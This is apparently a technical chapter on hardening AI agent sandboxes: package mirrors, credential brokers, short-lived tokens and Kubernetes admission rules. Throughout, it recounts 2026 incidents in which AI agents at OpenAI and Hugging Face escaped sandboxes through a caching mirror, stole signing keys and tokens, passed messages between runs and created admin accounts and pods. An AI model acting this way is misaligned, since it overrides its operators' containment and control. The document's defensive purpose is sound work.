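OpenAI's test sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet, but they could reach a package mirror that had one. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) points out that the mirror was on the allowlist, so connecting to it broke no network rule. OpenAI used a mirror to let agents install packages without contacting public registries and to make installations more reliable. A mirror can download a popular package once and supply it to thousands of runs, even when the public registry is down.

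### How a mirror becomes an indirect route

Many mirrors are caches that fetch packages on demand. Suppose the test-repair agent needs a package for handling dates:

1. The installer asks the mirror for the package, and the egress proxy allows the request.
2. If the mirror has a copy, it returns it.
3. If not, the mirror opens its own connection to the public registry, downloads the package, stores a copy and returns it.

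The sandbox's network rules apply only to the first step. In step 3, the mirror downloads the package from a separate machine, which needs internet access. If code in the sandbox can influence where the mirror connects, it can reach any site that the mirror can. OpenAI's mirror, JFrog's Artifactory, had internet access only for downloading packages, but OpenAI found that agents could make it send other requests.

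OpenAI also ran a web cache that gave some research runs access to internet content. On 26 May 2026, agents in one such workload found Hugging Face user tokens that people had exposed publicly. They used the tokens to create a repository and an application on Hugging Face through the cache, which forwarded both the write requests and the tokens that authorised them. A rule that passed only read requests and removed credentials would have prevented this. OpenAI has no evidence that the episode was connected to the July intrusion.

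Other shared services need the same scrutiny. A compiler cache stores the results of earlier builds, and a dataset store may download files it lacks. All sandboxes have to write to a log collector and none should read from it, the reverse of the access they need to a mirror. The operator should write down what each service on the allowlist can reach and what it will do at a caller's request.

### Separating runs in shared storage

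Sandboxes should only be able to read from the package mirror. With write access, an agent could leave files for other runs or replace a package that those runs will install. To add new packages, the operator needs a separate import program with its own credential and an endpoint that sandboxes can't reach. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) acknowledges that even a leftover upload credential can give agents a shared memory.

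Read-only access to a mirror may not keep runs separate if the mirror fetches files on demand, because a read request can add a file to the store that another run may then be able to see. The operator can avoid this by filling the store beforehand and turning off fetching, or by giving each run a private cache. Private caches need more storage and more downloads, but the orchestrator can delete each one with its sandbox. A task that needs to upload files should also get a private area for them.

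OpenAI had limited the types of request that agents could send to its rebuilt mirror, but the agents could still create the folders for their second message board without logging in. A rule allowing only read requests would have blocked this.

Each run also needs its own identity, such as a short-lived token, so that the operator can cut off one run without affecting the rest. Separate identities don't isolate runs by themselves, because two runs with different tokens can still exchange files if both tokens give access to the same folder.

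Anonymous access defeats the purpose of these identities. JFrog's *Artifactory 7.84.10 Self-Hosted* recommends giving anonymous users read-only access to the relevant repositories. That may suit packages meant for a whole company, but it is too permissive for code that nobody has read. At OpenAI, anonymous read access let a later run recover the stolen signing key. Anonymous write access is worse. In 2024, JFrog disclosed a flaw that let attackers alter cached packages. BeyondMachines' *JFrog Artifactory repository manager vulnerability allows cache poisoning attack* advised operators to disable anonymous access or remove the anonymous account's right to add to the cache, and then to install the patch.

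### Limiting what the service can do

A mirror should let callers request a package by name but not by address, and it should look for the package only at sources the operator has fixed in its settings. It should refuse to follow a redirect from one of those sources to a different site.

Software can fail to apply such a rule, so a firewall outside the mirror should also limit its outbound connections. The first outside site that agents reached through OpenAI's rebuilt mirror was the public bug tracker of an open-source project. A package mirror doesn't need to contact a bug tracker, and a firewall that permitted only package registries would have blocked the connection. But many public registries let anyone publish, so an agent with an account on a permitted registry could store material there and have the mirror fetch it. The firewall can't distinguish such a download from a normal one.

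The operator should also switch off every function that the sandboxes don't use. Artifactory handles packages for many programming languages and tools, and each format needs its own code. Six of the flaws that JFrog listed in July and August 2026 could be used to make the mirror send requests. Five of these were in features for Terraform, Ansible, Cargo, CocoaPods and version-control downloads, which a Python project doesn't need for its packages. The agents that stole the signing key on 13 July got in through the code that handles Ruby packages. A mirror that offered only Python packages would probably not have exposed any of this code.

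Rate limits protect mainly against overload. A cap on each run's requests would have made an outage like that of 4 July less likely, but it can't stop a short message such as the first note in the mirror, which was a single line. A run that hits the cap while installing a few dozen packages is probably also doing something else, so the operator should investigate.

### Digests, names and tags

A run also has to verify that the mirror returns the package it requested. The package's name can't guarantee this, because anyone who can change the mirror's records, or the cache behind them, can attach the name to different contents. Container image tags have the same weakness, since a publisher can move a tag such as `latest` to a newer image.

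A content digest is a code calculated from a file's contents. SHA-256, the most common method, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always produces the same digest, and changing a single byte produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same digest as a given one.

A container image's digest covers a short file called the manifest, which lists the digests of the image's layers. The container software downloads the manifest and checks that its digest matches the one requested. It then checks each layer against the digest listed in the manifest, so a change anywhere in the image causes a mismatch.

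If a later run had requested the trusted image by digest instead of by name, its container software would have made this check and rejected the image substituted on 9 July.

The expected digest must come from outside the mirror. Many registries publish a digest beside each file, which is enough to catch a damaged download, but an intruder who can replace the file may be able to replace the digest too. *Tracekit Box* pins the versions of its guest kernel and of Firecracker and checks both downloads by SHA-256. It also caches each file system it builds under the digest of the source image, so a changed image gets a new entry and can't silently replace an old one.

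Software projects can do the same with a lock file, which lists the exact version and digest of every package. In the test-repair job, the agent can edit the lock file in its private copy, so the service should keep the approved digests outside the sandbox and use them when it tests the finished patch in a clean sandbox. This check ensures that every run gets the approved version of each package, but that version could still contain malicious code.

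### Three ways to supply packages

| Design | What the sandbox can reach | Main risk | Convenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything preinstalled | No package service | A bad package in the image reaches every run that uses it | Installation takes no time, but each new package means a new image |
| Mirror of approved packages | A store with no internet access | An approved package is malicious, or an intruder takes over the store | Most projects work, but an unlisted package has to wait |
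| Live fetching through a cache | A service connected to the internet | The service becomes a route out, and newly published malware can get in | Almost any package is available at once |

Preinstalling packages is the safest option for a fixed set of tasks, because there is no package service to attack. It is less practical for a service that accepts any customer's project. One image with every common package would be very large, and two projects may need different versions of the same package. A separate image for each project avoids the version conflict, but someone has to rebuild it whenever the project's dependencies change.

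OpenAI used live fetching. Jason Keirstead, the chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told the news site The Stack that a caching proxy was "entirely unnecessary" for downloading packages. He thinks the agent should ask human operators or other agents to put the packages in a read-only location. He is right that installing software doesn't require the sandbox to reach an internet-connected service. But people could not keep up with requests from thousands of runs, and they might approve them as readily as Claude Code users approve commands. An agent handling the requests could follow malicious instructions hidden in one. A simple program with fixed rules seems a better choice for routine imports.

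### The mirror for the test-repair job

A mirror of approved packages suits the test-repair service best, because most Python projects use different combinations of packages from the same few thousand. The mirror has two parts that share no credentials. An importer can reach the internet but not the sandboxes, and a server can reach the sandboxes but not the internet.

Before a run starts, the importer prepares the packages:

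1. It reads the dependency list from the developer's last approved version of the project. The agent can't edit this version.
2. It downloads any missing packages from `pypi.org` and `files.pythonhosted.org`, the only hosts that its firewall permits. It takes ready-built packages where they exist and doesn't run them, because building a package from source can execute the author's code.
3. It checks each file against the digest in the lock file. If the project has no lock file, it records the digest of the file it received, which at least ensures that later runs get the same one.
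4. It applies fixed rules, such as refusing releases less than a week old, and sends exceptions to a person.
5. It adds the approved files to the store.

The server mounts the store as a read-only disk. It accepts only read requests for Python packages, and only from runs with a valid token. A limit of 2,000 requests per run should be ample, since a project with 200 packages needs about 600 if each package takes three, for its index page, description and file. The operator can adjust the limit after some real runs.

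If the agent asks for a package that isn't in the store, the server returns an error explaining that nobody has approved it. The server must not pass the name to the importer automatically, because a made-up name could carry project data to the public registry. Instead, the harness reports the missing package to the developer, who can approve it and restart the job. Having to wait for approval is the design's main inconvenience, and it will matter most when the right repair is to switch to a new package.

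An agent could still break into the server, but it could read or damage little from there. It could see what other runs install and send them altered files until someone restarted the server from a clean image. The digest check would catch those files before the developer received a patch that depended on them. The agent could not use the server to reach the internet or change the store.

### What OpenAI and JFrog changed

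OpenAI first tried to keep the mirror but restrict it. It withdrew the shared credential, blocked the functions that agents had exploited and limited the types of request allowed. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt mirror failed, but agents later found another way.

After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. It then blocked the research containers' access to Artifactory, and later removed Artifactory from that environment. It said it would isolate, restrict or replace any services that high-risk code could still reach.

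By October, OpenAI had moved much closer to the preinstalled design. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments for training and evaluating its most advanced models. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, links the change to a series of incidents. According to 机器之心's *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026), models now practise browsing and searching in an offline web environment, and their sandboxes can't reach the live internet, one another or OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI's tests still found that shared hardware and caches could carry small amounts of information between runs. OpenAI can prepare the material in advance because it sets its own training tasks, but the test-repair service can't fully do so for customers' projects.

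JFrog, meanwhile, published 43 Artifactory flaws in four batches. This table gives the version that completed each batch of fixes in the newest release series:

| Date in 2026 | Flaws | Highest severity | Main areas | Fixed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 July | 13 | High | Outbound requests, permissions, access tokens | 7.161.15 |
| 12 August | 25 | High | Cached content, anonymous access, private package data | 7.161.16 |
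| 25 August | 4 | High | Outbound requests, permissions | 7.161.19 |
| 28 August | 1 | Critical | Administrator access | 7.161.20 |

Many of these flaws may have been unrelated to the intrusion. Willison points out in a post about Hugging Face's timeline that the release notes for the July version credit eight of them to OpenAI staff. JFrog updated the software for its cloud customers, but companies that host their own copy, as OpenAI did, had to install the new versions themselves.

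JFrog argues that the speed of repair is now the leading factor in security, and reports that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. Fast patching helps, but only against flaws that someone has reported. The flaw behind the July escape was unknown when OpenAI rebuilt its mirror. Under the default settings, the critical flaw of 28 August could give administrator access to anyone who could reach the mirror over the network, and every sandbox that installs packages from a mirror must be able to reach it.

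## The credential service

The package mirror in the test-repair job accepts requests only from runs with a valid token. The credential service issues those tokens and also protects longer-lived secrets, such as the key to the customer's private code repository. A stolen secret can still work after the sandbox is gone, so the operator has to decide who holds each secret, what it permits and when it expires.

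### Keeping secrets out of the sandbox

The strongest way to protect a secret is to keep it out of the sandbox, because then nobody can steal it from there, even an attacker who becomes administrator of the guest kernel. In Claude Cowork, for example, the user's credentials stay in the host computer's keychain, and the virtual machine receives only a token with reduced rights for that session. Anthropic designed the token so that revoking it doesn't affect the user's own credentials.

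Operators often break this rule by passing secrets to a program as environment variables, which are named settings that a program receives when it starts. Delinea says that environment variables don't expire and leave no record of who read them. The malicious dataset that an agent uploaded to Hugging Face on 11 July 2026 made a production worker return its environment variables without running any of the agent's code. Those variables included cloud keys and a fixed password for an internal database, and agents logged in to that database the same day. The flaw exposed every secret in the worker's environment, although security teams often treat flaws that only expose files as less serious than flaws that run code.

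### One request through a broker

A run may still need a service that requires a credential. A broker is a program outside the sandbox that adds the credential to the run's requests. Tailscale, whose software Hugging Face used for its private network, considers a broker one of two main alternatives to long-lived credentials. The other is a vault that stores a long-lived credential, never gives it back, and uses it to issue short-lived ones. Tailscale, which sells a broker, says such vaults take a lot of work to set up and maintain.

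In the test-repair job, the egress proxy can be the broker, because it already decrypts requests to the package mirror:

1. The installer in the sandbox asks for a package and sends no credential.
2. The request reaches the proxy over a channel that belongs to this sandbox's microVM. The proxy identifies the run by the channel, because code in the sandbox could put another run's name in the request.
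3. The proxy checks that the run is still active and that its rules permit the request.
4. It removes any credential that the code has added and attaches the run's own token.
5. It forwards the request to the mirror, which checks the token and returns the package.
6. The proxy makes sure that the reply doesn't contain the token, then passes the package to the installer and logs the request.

The check in step 6 is necessary because some servers repeat parts of a request in their replies. OpenAI lists capturing reflected credentials among the methods its agents used in July.

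Docker's sandboxes have a similar broker for AI services. The broker is a proxy on the host that adds the user's key to each request, and Docker says the key is not stored in the virtual machine unless the user puts it there. Some programs won't start without a key, so an operator may have to give them a dummy value for the broker to replace.

A broker holds credentials for many runs, so a bug that sends a credential to the wrong destination, like the flaw in *Tracekit Box*'s proxy, can do serious harm. The broker should tie each credential to a single destination and block attempts to send it anywhere else.

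### What the code can still do

Code in the sandbox can't steal a credential that only the broker holds, but it can make any request that the broker permits. Docker, for example, leaves the private keys for SSH, a protocol for logging in to other machines, in a helper program on the host. By default, any process in the sandbox can use that program to authenticate or sign data. If the developer's key also opens a production server, and the network rules allow the connection, a poisoned package could log in to the server without reading the key.

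Users can switch off this forwarding. If a run needs a credential, the broker should permit particular operations, such as downloading one repository, and refuse everything else on the same site. A broker also limits how long the code can misuse a credential, because the code loses access when the orchestrator deletes the sandbox.

### Tokens for a single run

The credential that the broker attaches should itself permit very little. A token for run 4821 could contain these fields:

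| Field | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | `run-4821` | The mirror's log shows which run made the request |
| Audience (intended recipient) | `packages.internal` | Other services should reject the token |
| Permission | Read packages | The run can't upload anything |
| Expiry | 10 minutes after issue | The token then stops working |

The credential service signs the token, and changing any field makes the signature invalid. The limits set in these fields depend on the recipient checking every field. A service that checks only the signature would accept a token meant for a different service.

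A program has to prove its identity before it can receive a token. A stored password would give the operator another long-lived secret to protect. Workload identity avoids this by having the platform that started the program confirm its identity. SPIFFE, an open standard, gives each program a name and a short-lived signed document that proves it. The software that issues the document first checks facts such as which machine the program is running on. OpenID Connect is a standard for signed statements of identity that another organisation's systems can check. Hugging Face uses it to connect its deployment pipeline to the platform that stores its secrets. Since June 2026, users have also been able to publish models from automated builds without a stored Hugging Face token, according to Hugging Face (2026).

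Kubernetes, a widely used orchestrator, runs containers in groups called pods and gives programs identities called service accounts. A bound service-account token has an audience and an expiry time, and is tied to one pod. Kubernetes rejects the token once that pod is gone, but a recipient that checks the signature without querying Kubernetes will accept the token until it expires.

By default, Kubernetes puts a service-account token in every pod. The code in a sandbox has no reason to contact Kubernetes, so the operator should turn this off.

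Bound tokens didn't stop the agents at Hugging Face, because the agents could request new ones. Once the cluster accepted them as one of its nodes, they asked Kubernetes for the tokens of a storage driver with much broader rights and received ones valid for 24 hours. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026), an analysis drafted with AI and reviewed by a person, notes that anyone allowed to request a token can also choose its audience. Kubernetes 1.33 limits which audiences a node can choose, but not which service account the token is for. Operators therefore have to control who can request tokens as carefully as what each token permits.

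### The cloud metadata service

The agents obtained the node's identity from the cloud metadata service. Software on a rented cloud machine can request facts about the machine from this service, along with temporary credentials to act as the machine. The service requires no password because normally only software on the machine can reach it. This is convenient when one owner controls all the software, but dangerous when the machine also runs pods containing code that nobody has read.

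Hugging Face had one relevant check, an allowlist in the dataset software. It rejected every attempt when agents first tried to make a worker fetch the metadata address. Later, the agents ran their own code in the worker's pod and contacted the service directly, bypassing the dataset software. A network rule would have covered both routes.

On Amazon's cloud, an operator can limit how many network hops the service's reply may travel. With a limit of one, the reply reaches the node but not a pod with its own network. trackr.live warns that pods sharing the node's network can still receive it, so untrusted code should never run in one. Some storage drivers need the metadata service, so the operator should test the limit before applying it everywhere. A microVM whose only route leads to the egress proxy doesn't need this setting, as long as the proxy blocks requests to metadata addresses.

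The node's identity should also have very few permissions, in case the block fails. OpenAI reports that one agent took a node's temporary credentials and could read information about that node and its pod. Its attempts to list more of the cluster or read stored secrets failed.

### How long a stolen token works

If a token lasts L minutes and someone steals it t minutes after issue, it remains usable for L − t minutes unless the credential service revokes it first. The lifetimes here are illustrative, and the theft always happens after 5 minutes:

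| Lifetime (L) | Time left (L − t) |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 55 minutes |
| 24 hours | 23 hours 55 minutes |
| One year | Almost a year |
| No expiry | Until someone revokes it |

If theft is equally likely at any moment in the token's life, the thief has L/2 minutes on average.

A short token lifetime can limit a thief's access more than quick revocation does. Suppose a thief steals a 24-hour token five minutes after issue, and the credential service revokes it 40 minutes later. With a 15-minute token, the thief would have had only 10 minutes to use it, even if nobody noticed the theft.

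Revocation usually takes much longer than that. *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that 64% of the valid secrets that the security company GitGuardian found in 2022 still worked in January 2026. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports that a scan of every public dataset on Hugging Face found 221,303 working credentials. Truffle Security, which ran the scan, has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells software for finding leaked secrets, but the 14 credentials that an OpenAI agent found in a public dataset show that the problem is real.

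Short lifetimes are less useful against a fast attacker. *Breached in 86 seconds* (Sharma and Sedai, 2026) reconstructs an attack in which identity credentials left a cluster 86 seconds after a malicious package arrived in a pod. A 15-minute token stolen 86 seconds after issue would still work for 13 minutes and 34 seconds. That is plenty of time for an automated program, so the token also has to permit very little.

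The formula assumes that the thief can't renew the token. If code in the sandbox can ask for a new token whenever the old one expires, an attacker there has access for as long as the run lasts. The broker should therefore handle renewals, and the credential service should stop them when the run ends.

### One credential for 1,000 runs

Suppose, again for illustration, that 1,000 runs each have an independent 0.1% chance of leaking the credential they use.

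| | One shared credential | 1,000 separate credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one leak | 63% | 63% |
| Runs whose access one leak exposes | 1,000 | 1 |
| Runs that revocation interrupts | 1,000 | 1 |
| Runs that could have made a suspicious request | 1,000 | 1 |
| Average number of runs exposed | 632 | 1 |

Giving each run its own credential greatly reduces the damage from a leak, though it doesn't make a leak less likely. Real leaks often happen together, since one poisoned package could steal the credentials of every run that installs it. Even then, the operator could tell from the logs which runs had lost their credentials. With a shared credential, like OpenAI's package credential, every request looks the same.

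Hugging Face had used one credential for a connector that gave full administrator rights on many clusters. According to Delinea, the agents that stole it had control of two clusters within a second. They found it in a single stored object that held 136 keys, all readable at once. Separate credentials are much less useful if one read request can return them all.

The same object contained the key to Hugging Face's private network. The key was reusable, and agents enrolled 181 devices with it, whereas a single-use key would have admitted at most one.

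### Stolen signing keys

The credential service signs each token with a private key, and the service that receives the token checks the signature with the matching public key. The receiving service trusts the token because only the credential service should be able to sign it. Someone who steals the private key can create a new token whenever the old one expires and choose its subject, audience, permissions and lifetime. In the formula, t returns to zero with each new token, so a shorter L doesn't help.

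Besides the key to OpenAI's package mirror, agents stole a key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens. Accounts differ on how the agents used the tokens they forged with this key. Delinea, working from Hugging Face's timeline, says the agents were seen using the forged tokens only to read their own private datasets. OpenAI reports that an agent used a forged token to download the 731 MB file of test data from a user's account.

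Forged tokens don't appear in the credential service's log, because the service never created them. An operator could catch some of them by giving every token a serial number and searching the recipients' logs for numbers that the service never issued.

Hugging Face kept its signing key in the cluster's store of secrets. Encrypting the store would not have helped, as trackr.live explains, because Kubernetes decrypts a secret for any caller with permission to read it, and the agents had gained that permission.

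A hardware security module is a safer place for the key, because it signs data but never releases the key. Cloud providers offer key services that work similarly. Code running inside the package mirror could read the mirror's key. If a separate device had held that key, agents that controlled the mirror might still have been able to request administrator tokens, but they could not have left a copy of the key in the cache for another run to find on 19 July.

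An intruder who can get the device to sign anything doesn't need a copy of the key while that access lasts. trackr.live therefore recommends putting a small signing program in front of the key to check each token's subject, audience and lifetime, limit the rate of signing and keep its own log. In the test-repair service, this program would reject a request for a token that lasted a year or gave administrator rights. The drawback is that every new token requires a call to the key service, so issuing tokens takes longer and stops if that service fails.

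If the signing key is stolen, the operator has to replace it, because the thief could still make new tokens after individual ones are revoked. Replacement takes effect only when recipients stop accepting the old public key, and many keep a stored copy. If a recipient refreshes its copy every 60 minutes, it could accept forged tokens for up to an hour after the operator withdraws the old key. Recipients accept both keys for a while in a routine replacement so that current tokens keep working, but after a theft they should drop the old key immediately, even though running jobs will then need new tokens.

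### Protecting the credential service

The credential service is a target because an intruder who controls it doesn't need to attack sandboxes one by one. After agents took control of an OpenAI cluster on 19 July, they obtained access tokens for three systems they should not have been able to reach from one cluster: the company's secrets service, its system for managing cloud permissions and its automated build platform. They used the tokens to create the new load balancers.

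The service therefore needs protections of its own:

- **Separate administrators and network.** The people who run the package mirror or the sandbox hosts should have no rights over the credential service. It should also have its own cloud account, so that taking over a cluster doesn't give access to it.
- **No route from sandboxes.** The proxy and the orchestrator can request tokens, but only administrators on a separate network can reach the functions that change rules or replace keys. Code in a sandbox can reach neither.
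- **Limits on issue.** The service caps the number and lifetime of tokens for each run, and refuses callers it can't identify. OpenAI's rebuilt mirror had no such limits when it issued one-year tokens to anonymous callers.
- **Logs kept elsewhere.** The service sends each record immediately to a store where it can add entries but not change or delete them. An intruder who takes over the service then can't erase the evidence.

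If the credential service fails, new runs should wait until it recovers. A shared emergency key would let them start, but it would bring back the weakness that separate tokens remove.

Narrow permissions stopped some of the agents' actions at Hugging Face. Delinea counts 84 refused operations against the credential store and cluster keys. The node's limited rights also blocked every attempt to change cloud resources, but those refusals are weaker evidence because the agents had marked the destructive requests as trial runs.

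Paying a supplier to store secrets doesn't remove the risk. *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys* (Heaton, 2026) lists six suppliers that disclosed leaked secrets in one week of October 2026. One was Zeabur, a platform for running applications, where an attacker read about 3.2 million customer settings of the kind that often hold keys and passwords. Zeabur's administrator tokens never expired, and the company had overlooked them when it replaced credentials after a breach in August. An expiry date would have disabled the tokens without anyone having to remember them.

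### Hugging Face's repairs

In its first disclosure, on 16 July, Hugging Face said that it had replaced the affected credentials and begun a wider replacement as a precaution. Its later timeline gives more detail, which Delinea summarises. The main credential repairs were these:

| What failed | Missing control | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A worker's pod could obtain the node's identity | A network block on the metadata service | Hugging Face blocked access from pods for all workloads |
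| One connector credential opened many clusters | A separate, limited credential for each cluster | It shut the connector down and began rebuilding it |
| Agents could read long-lived keys and passwords | Short-lived credentials based on workload identity | It replaced all its infrastructure credentials and extended workload identity |
| Agents could read the signing key | A key service that never releases the key | It replaced the signing key |
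| Stolen credentials worked from outside networks | A check on where each request comes from | It committed to stricter checks and alerts |

Hugging Face replaced credentials even on clusters that the agents never entered. Delinea explains that when credentials are shared and long-lived, a company can't prove what an intruder didn't reach, so it has to replace them all. Delinea sells software for managing credentials, but SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also recommends short-lived credentials with minimal permissions.

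Of these repairs, blocking metadata access probably gives the most protection for the effort, because a configuration change cuts off a whole route from pod to node. Replacing the signing key was necessary, but the new key would be just as exposed if kept in the same kind of store.

### Credentials for the test-repair job

The sandbox for the test-repair job holds no credentials. Programs outside it hold four, all for the same run:

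| Credential | Holder | What it permits | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository read token | Orchestrator | Copying one repository | Revoked before the sandbox starts |
| Package token | Egress proxy | Reading approved packages from the mirror | 10 minutes, renewable during the run |
| Model token | Harness | Queries to one model, up to a spending limit | 30 minutes |
| Repository write token | Publishing program | Pushing one branch | Revoked after the push |

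The orchestrator registers run 4821 with the credential service, copies the customer's tracked files and starts the sandbox. The proxy authenticates with its workload identity and requests a package token for the run. A 30-minute run needs three tokens, but the credential service allows five to leave room for early renewals and a proxy restart.

A package token lasts 10 minutes, so one stolen from the proxy 4 minutes after issue works for another 6. An intruder who took over the proxy could also request the remaining tokens for the runs it serves, but those tokens would only allow reading packages. When a run ends, the credential service refuses further renewals, and the run's last package token expires within 10 minutes.

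The read and write tokens are separate because a developer may never approve the agent's patch. The credential service creates the write token only after approval. At Hugging Face, by contrast, the key that agents used to propose a code change could both read and write.

When a model provider offers only long-lived keys, a second broker should hold the key and add it to the harness's requests. A project's tests may need a password for an outside service, such as a payment company. The sandbox has no route to that service, so the customer should supply a simulated version and a dummy password for the tests.

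The credential service relies on the orchestrator's list of active runs, so anyone who can create a job can also get that job's tokens.

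## The scheduler and the task orchestrator

Code that takes over one sandbox can misuse one job, but if code can send commands to the orchestrator, it can start more jobs, choose their privileges and, through the scheduler, place them beside other customers' work. Deleting one of those sandboxes does little to stop the intruder, who can request another.

An administrator can declare how many copies of a pod should exist, and Kubernetes starts another when one is deleted or crashes. This keeps a website running after a crash, but it would also keep replacing an intruder's pods until someone deleted the declaration. In July 2026, agents created pods in two of Hugging Face's connected clusters. At OpenAI, agents that had become cluster administrators created a privileged pod with access to its host's files. OpenAI terminated six pods that agents had created.

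### One job from submission to deletion

A test-repair job goes through nine steps:

| Step | What happens | What the service trusts | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission | The developer names a project, a version of its code and a task | Nothing in the request | A fixed template sets the image, limits and network rules |
| Authentication | The developer signs in | The sign-in service | A separate account for each developer |
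| Policy check | The orchestrator decides whether the job may run | Its own records of customers and projects | Access rules and job caps |
| Placement | The scheduler picks a machine | Labels that administrators put on machines | A separate pool for untrusted code |
| Identity | The orchestrator names the job run 4821 | Its record of which microVM belongs to the run | The code can't state or change its own name |
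| Launch | The host starts the sandbox | The approved image's digest | Admission control |
| Collection | The harness fetches the patch | Nothing that the sandbox returns | A size limit, a fixed format and the patch checks |
| Retry | The orchestrator starts a new run after a machine fails | The platform's report of the failure | A cap on attempts |
| Deletion | The orchestrator deletes the sandbox | The host's confirmation | A regular search for leftover sandboxes |

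The template matters because anyone with permission to create a pod in Kubernetes can also choose its service account and mount secrets from the same namespace. (A Kubernetes namespace is a named section of a cluster, unrelated to Linux namespaces.) Customers should therefore never send requests to Kubernetes themselves. The orchestrator sends them instead and creates the pods in a namespace that holds no secrets.

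A job can also start without a developer requesting it. The general-purpose assistants that Pirch and colleagues studied respond to messages, calls from other programs and timers. Anyone can comment on a public project, so if a comment can start a repair job, the policy check has to confirm that the commenter works on the project.

The orchestrator assigns each run's identity because code that chose its own could use that of another customer's run and receive that customer's data. Similarly, when a sandbox reports that its machine has failed, the orchestrator checks with the platform before retrying the run, because code in the sandbox could have faked the report.

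After deletion, a small program compares the sandboxes on each host with the orchestrator's list. A sandbox that matches no job is either a leftover or something an intruder started. This check would miss sandboxes an intruder started through the orchestrator, since those would be on the list.

### Keeping sandboxes away from the management interface

A management interface is an address that accepts commands such as creating a pod. A Kubernetes cluster has a central one, the API server, and a smaller one on each node, where a program called the kubelet starts and manages pods. Both interfaces need protection. Agents at Hugging Face used access to a kubelet as a step toward gaining administrator rights on a production machine.

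In the test-repair service, the host's firewall already drops all traffic from the sandbox except what goes to the egress proxy. The proxy must refuse connections to both interfaces, and administrators should reach them over a separate network. This separation holds only partly if code escapes to the host, because the kubelet there has to contact the API server.

The sandbox should be able to return results without being able to issue commands. The harness starts every exchange by sending a command to the microVM, then reads the reply up to a limit of perhaps 10 MB. The sandbox can't open a connection to the harness or the orchestrator. An agent may need another sandbox, for example to test a repair on a second version of Python. The harness can offer a tool that lets the agent choose only a version from a short list, and the orchestrator fills in the other settings from its template.

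The orchestrator's role should only let it create, inspect and delete pods in the sandbox namespace. It doesn't need to change roles, admission rules, machine labels or the network. Add-on programs in the cluster need the same scrutiny. Many clusters run operators, which are programs that manage an application through the Kubernetes API server. *OperTraitors* (Yakim, 2026) warns that operators can hold excessive permissions and introduces a tool for finding them. An intruder who takes over an operator gets its permissions without touching the orchestrator.

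OpenAI's repairs partly address this kind of power. The company barred workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries, blocked the creation of internet-facing load balancers, and deleted the private links between its research containers and its web cache. A ban on public load balancers is strongest in the cloud account's own policy, where a cluster administrator can't edit it. No credential in the cluster should be able to change that policy either. One of the tokens that agents obtained on 19 July was for OpenAI's system for managing cloud permissions.

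### How Kubernetes refuses a privileged pod

Kubernetes can reject a dangerous pod even if the caller has permission to create pods. It does this with admission controllers, pieces of code that check a request after the API server has approved the caller and before it saves the result.

Suppose an intruder steals the orchestrator's credential and asks for a privileged pod that mounts the host's files. A privileged pod has most of its isolation switched off. iximiuz Labs' *Tutorial on Kubernetes* sets out the stages that such a request goes through:

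1. The API server authenticates the caller. The credential is genuine, so the request passes.
2. It checks the caller's permissions. The orchestrator may create pods in the sandbox namespace, so the request passes again. A request for any other namespace would fail here.
3. It converts the request into a structured object and fills in default values.
4. Mutating admission controllers may change the object. In the test-repair service, one could add the setting that runs the pod in a microVM.
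5. The API server checks that the object has the correct format.
6. Validating admission controllers examine the result but can't change it. One of them, PodSecurity, finds the privileged setting and the host-file mount, and rejects the request.

The API server saves only requests that pass every stage, so this pod never reaches a machine. Validation comes after mutation because, in the reverse order, a faulty mutating controller could add a host-file mount that nothing would check.

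PodSecurity applies one of three levels. Kubernetes' *Pod Security Standards* define Privileged, which has no restrictions, and two stricter levels:

| Setting | Baseline | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged container | Refused | Refused |
| Use of the host's network or process list | Refused | Refused |
| Host-file mount | Refused | Refused |
| Running as administrator | Allowed | Refused |
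| Gaining extra rights while running | Allowed | Refused |
| System-call filter | The pod may not explicitly switch it off | The pod must explicitly have one |
| Separate administrator powers | The pod may add any of 13 | The pod drops all and may add back one |

The operator chooses a level by putting a label on the namespace. Kubernetes' *Pod Security Admission* describes three modes, which can be combined: "enforce" rejects a pod that breaks the rules, "audit" logs the violation, and "warn" shows the user a warning. The example in Kubernetes' *Enforce Pod Security Standards with Namespace Labels* enforces Baseline and warns about anything that fails Restricted. It also pins the version of the rules so that an upgrade doesn't unexpectedly block working pods.

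PodSecurity is on by default, but a namespace without a label gets the Privileged level unless an administrator has changed the cluster's defaults. A wrong setting is easy to miss. The security company Trend Micro publishes a hardening check, described as following guidance from the US National Security Agency, that calls for the Restricted level and a ban on host-file mounts. The check tells administrators to set these as annotations, but Kubernetes reads the level from labels, a different kind of tag, so someone who followed the wording exactly would get no enforcement.

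The Restricted level suits the proxy, the package mirror and the harness, none of which needs administrator rights. It would break many test-repair jobs, because package installers often need those rights. According to the Kubernetes documentation, such limits matter less when a pod has no direct access to the host's kernel, and no single level is recommended for sandboxed pods. The test-repair sandboxes can therefore use Baseline, provided that they run in microVMs. PodSecurity doesn't check this, and Kubernetes has no standard way to tell whether a pod is sandboxed, so the operator has to add a rule that rejects any pod without the microVM setting.

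### Allowing only signed images

An acceptable pod can still run the wrong program. In July, an agent altered an image in OpenAI's package mirror so that the evaluation system itself would launch it as the target of the agent's test. That would only have required the system to create or restart a target container that requested the image by its trusted name.

An admission rule can prevent this by requiring that each image be specified by its digest and that the operator's build system have signed that digest. The digest identifies the image's exact contents, and the signature shows that the build system approved them. When the orchestrator requests a pod, a checking program looks up the signature and verifies it with the build system's public key. If the request gives only the image's name, or if there is no valid signature, the API server rejects the pod.

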